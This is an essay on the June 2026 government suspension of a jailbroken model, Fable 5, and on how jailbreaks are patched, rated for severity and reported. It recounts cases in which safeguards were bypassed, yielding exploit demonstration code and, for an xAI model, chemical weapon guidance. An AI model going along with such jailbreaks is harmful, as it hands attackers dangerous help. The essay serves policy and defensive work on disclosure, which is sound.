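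Patching quickly matters because a public jailbreak works until it is fixed. Suppose people use one 50 times a day, and each use has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 39 percent if the fix takes ten days and 5 percent if it takes one day.

The company can't start work on a fix until it sees an example of the attack, though. It may never see one if the attacker keeps the method private and uses it only a few times.

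### The suspension of Fable 5

In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Testers from the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. A source close to the company says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic told the government about the launch several times in advance, and that the government didn't object.

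On the evening of 11 June, two days after the launch, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The call was surprising because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

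Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Axios' source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, and cited a national security threat without giving details.

The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. (A company that can't establish its customers' nationality is also a long way from establishing which of them it can trust with dangerous abilities.)

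Anthropic replied the same day that the method was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic later reported that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

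Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders ask every day.

The administration seems to have judged the danger by what the model could do, rather than by what the researchers had got it to do. An official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, only the safeguards keep exceptional hacking abilities from the public, so any bypass is serious. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the shutdown would not have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Wired reported that the government demanded that Anthropic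 block all jailbreaks.

Anthropic has the better case that the jailbreak gave an attacker very little. But it goes too far in calling the results routine defensive work. Its list of blocked uses, published in July, includes exploit development as a high-risk use, and one of Amazon's results was code that demonstrated an exploit. The safeguards therefore seem to have missed something they were meant to stop, however simple it was. Anthropic's statement of 12 June didn't mention that code.

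The small bypass is also weak evidence for the large danger that the administration inferred from it. Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless but close to harmful ones, and a prompt that gets these requests through may be useless for anything worse. It would have been more worrying if Amazon's researchers had used the same method to find vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 could find, but nothing Anthropic or Axios reported suggests that they did.

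### What the patch achieved

On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described this as a fragile truce.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that, according to its announcement, blocks the reported technique in "over 99%" of cases. (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the rate as 99.9 percent.) Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the answer may contain some information but not enough to help an attacker. It also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

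So a company can block a reported method in less than three weeks, and perhaps much faster, since some of that time went on negotiations. But the patch is narrow. Tom's Hardware points out that the classifier targets the reported prompt and leaves the model's abilities unchanged, so Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The figure of over 99 percent is for a static attack, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop an adaptive one.

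The patch also made the model less useful. Anthropic says the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. According to CyberScoop, some security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 blocked much of their routine defensive work. If a company had to block every reported jailbreak, however minor, its model would block more and more harmless requests. Defenders would be affected most, since attackers who wanted only minor help could use a different model.

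No leading model is known to meet a standard of "no jailbreaks", and Anthropic warned when it launched Fable 5 that people would probably find some. In June it argued that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt the release of new frontier models, which seems right. Fable 5 still didn't meet the standard when it returned. The government accepted a fix for one technique, along with promises to give its testers earlier access and to report serious jailbreaks faster.

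The complaint that Anthropic was too slow to act suggests a more workable requirement, in which a regulator could set a deadline for responding to each reported jailbreak, with less time for more serious ones. Companies can meet a deadline even if they can't make an unbreakable model. But the company and the regulator would first have to agree on how serious a jailbreak is, and in June they had no common way to judge this.

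### Rating a jailbreak

Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a draft severity scale, which it published in early July. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own ratings, which Ferreira compares to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's draft has close equivalents of the Forum's three measures (capability gain, scope and ease of deployment) and also includes discoverability, meaning how easily an attacker could obtain the method.

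In Anthropic's draft, assessors score a jailbreak on each of the four measures and add up the scores. The total determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Assessors can raise the final level if it seems too low for the danger, for instance because no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

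As an invented example, suppose that a tester gets a model to find well-hidden flaws in many kinds of software, and that no other available tool can find them. The method takes an expert dozens of attempts, and the tester tells only the developer. The ratings might then change as follows:

| Measure | Tester reports it privately | Someone posts a version that works first time | Freely available models can do the same |
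|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High | High | None |
| Breadth, or scope | High | High | Not scored |
| Ease of use | Low | High | Not scored |
| Discoverability (Anthropic's draft only) | None | Highest | Not scored |

On the Forum's three measures, the private report would rate high for capability gain and scope but low for ease of deployment. The developer should fix the vulnerability soon, but probably has some time. Once a simple version of the attack is online, the fix becomes urgent, even though the model hasn't changed. The last column is realistic too, since Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 in cyber tests within about five months.

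By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would get level 0, because every tested model could do the same. That rating may well be right, but Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute and tested the other models itself, which is a good reason for someone else to do the grading. The score also covers only what a method has been shown to unlock, while the government worried about what a similar method might unlock next.

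Rating jailbreaks by adding up scores suits cyberattacks better than biology. A narrow, little-known jailbreak that takes great skill to use would score low on three of Anthropic's four measures. That is reasonable if it reveals one flaw in one program, but badly misleading if it gives a capable group the missing step for a biological weapon. Anthropic's draft covers only cyber jailbreaks, and even there it lets assessors raise the level when a single output is dangerous enough. In biology, assessors would probably have to do this routinely.

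### Reporting a jailbreak

A company can patch and grade only the jailbreaks it knows about, and researchers who find one often have no good way to report it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe this problem partly from Barton-Cooper's own experience. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, found a universal jailbreak for a model from xAI (now SpaceXAI). Barton-Cooper emailed the company's safety address with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

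In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bug bounties that pay people for finding jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company grades their reports by criteria they can't see. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. It's unclear whether researchers may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

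Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and relies on feedback buttons in its products for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a jailbreak method. They also dispute Google's argument, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Results from Peng and colleagues support them, though blocking most attacks of one class doesn't fix the underlying weakness.

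Anthropic's newer programme covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and doesn't pay, but it is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, since Anthropic set up the programme after the government had forced it to suspend the model. That is plausible, but an open channel is also safer for software flaws that other models can already find than for instructions for making a weapon.

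They ask developers to make several changes now:

- Limit non-disclosure agreements to full prompts and harmful answers, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and can warn governments and other affected companies.
- Publish the grading criteria, and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals.
- Accept reports all year round and for all the main kinds of harm.
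- Share jailbreaks and fixes with one another regularly.

Member companies of the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement, signed in March 2025, to exchange information about jailbreaks, poisoned data and other weaknesses, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish how much they use the agreement.

In the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them by one set of criteria, and alert every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would have a limited period to fix the problem. After that, the researcher could publish and collect a reward paid by the companies, and the clearing house would publish how long each company took. They model it on CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026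 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, but it depends on developers choosing to respond.

A clearing house would also help outsiders judge public claims about jailbreaks. In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker who often posts results online, claimed to have found a universal jailbreak. No neutral body routinely tests such claims, grades them and reports whether the developer has fixed the problem, so outsiders have to rely on the jailbreaker, who gains attention from a serious finding, or the developer, who would rather call it minor.

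Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for many developers, and so has an interest in how companies treat outside findings. Even so, most of the proposals for individual companies would cost little, and Anthropic's cyber programme shows that a leading developer can accept reports without silencing the people who submit them.

The clearing house is harder to get right. Developers can usually publish the details of an ordinary software flaw safely once they have fixed it, but a patched jailbreak may still work after a little rewording, or on another model. For the most dangerous methods, the clearing house might therefore have to publish only that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the fix took. It would also hold a collection of working attacks that criminals and foreign governments would want to steal.
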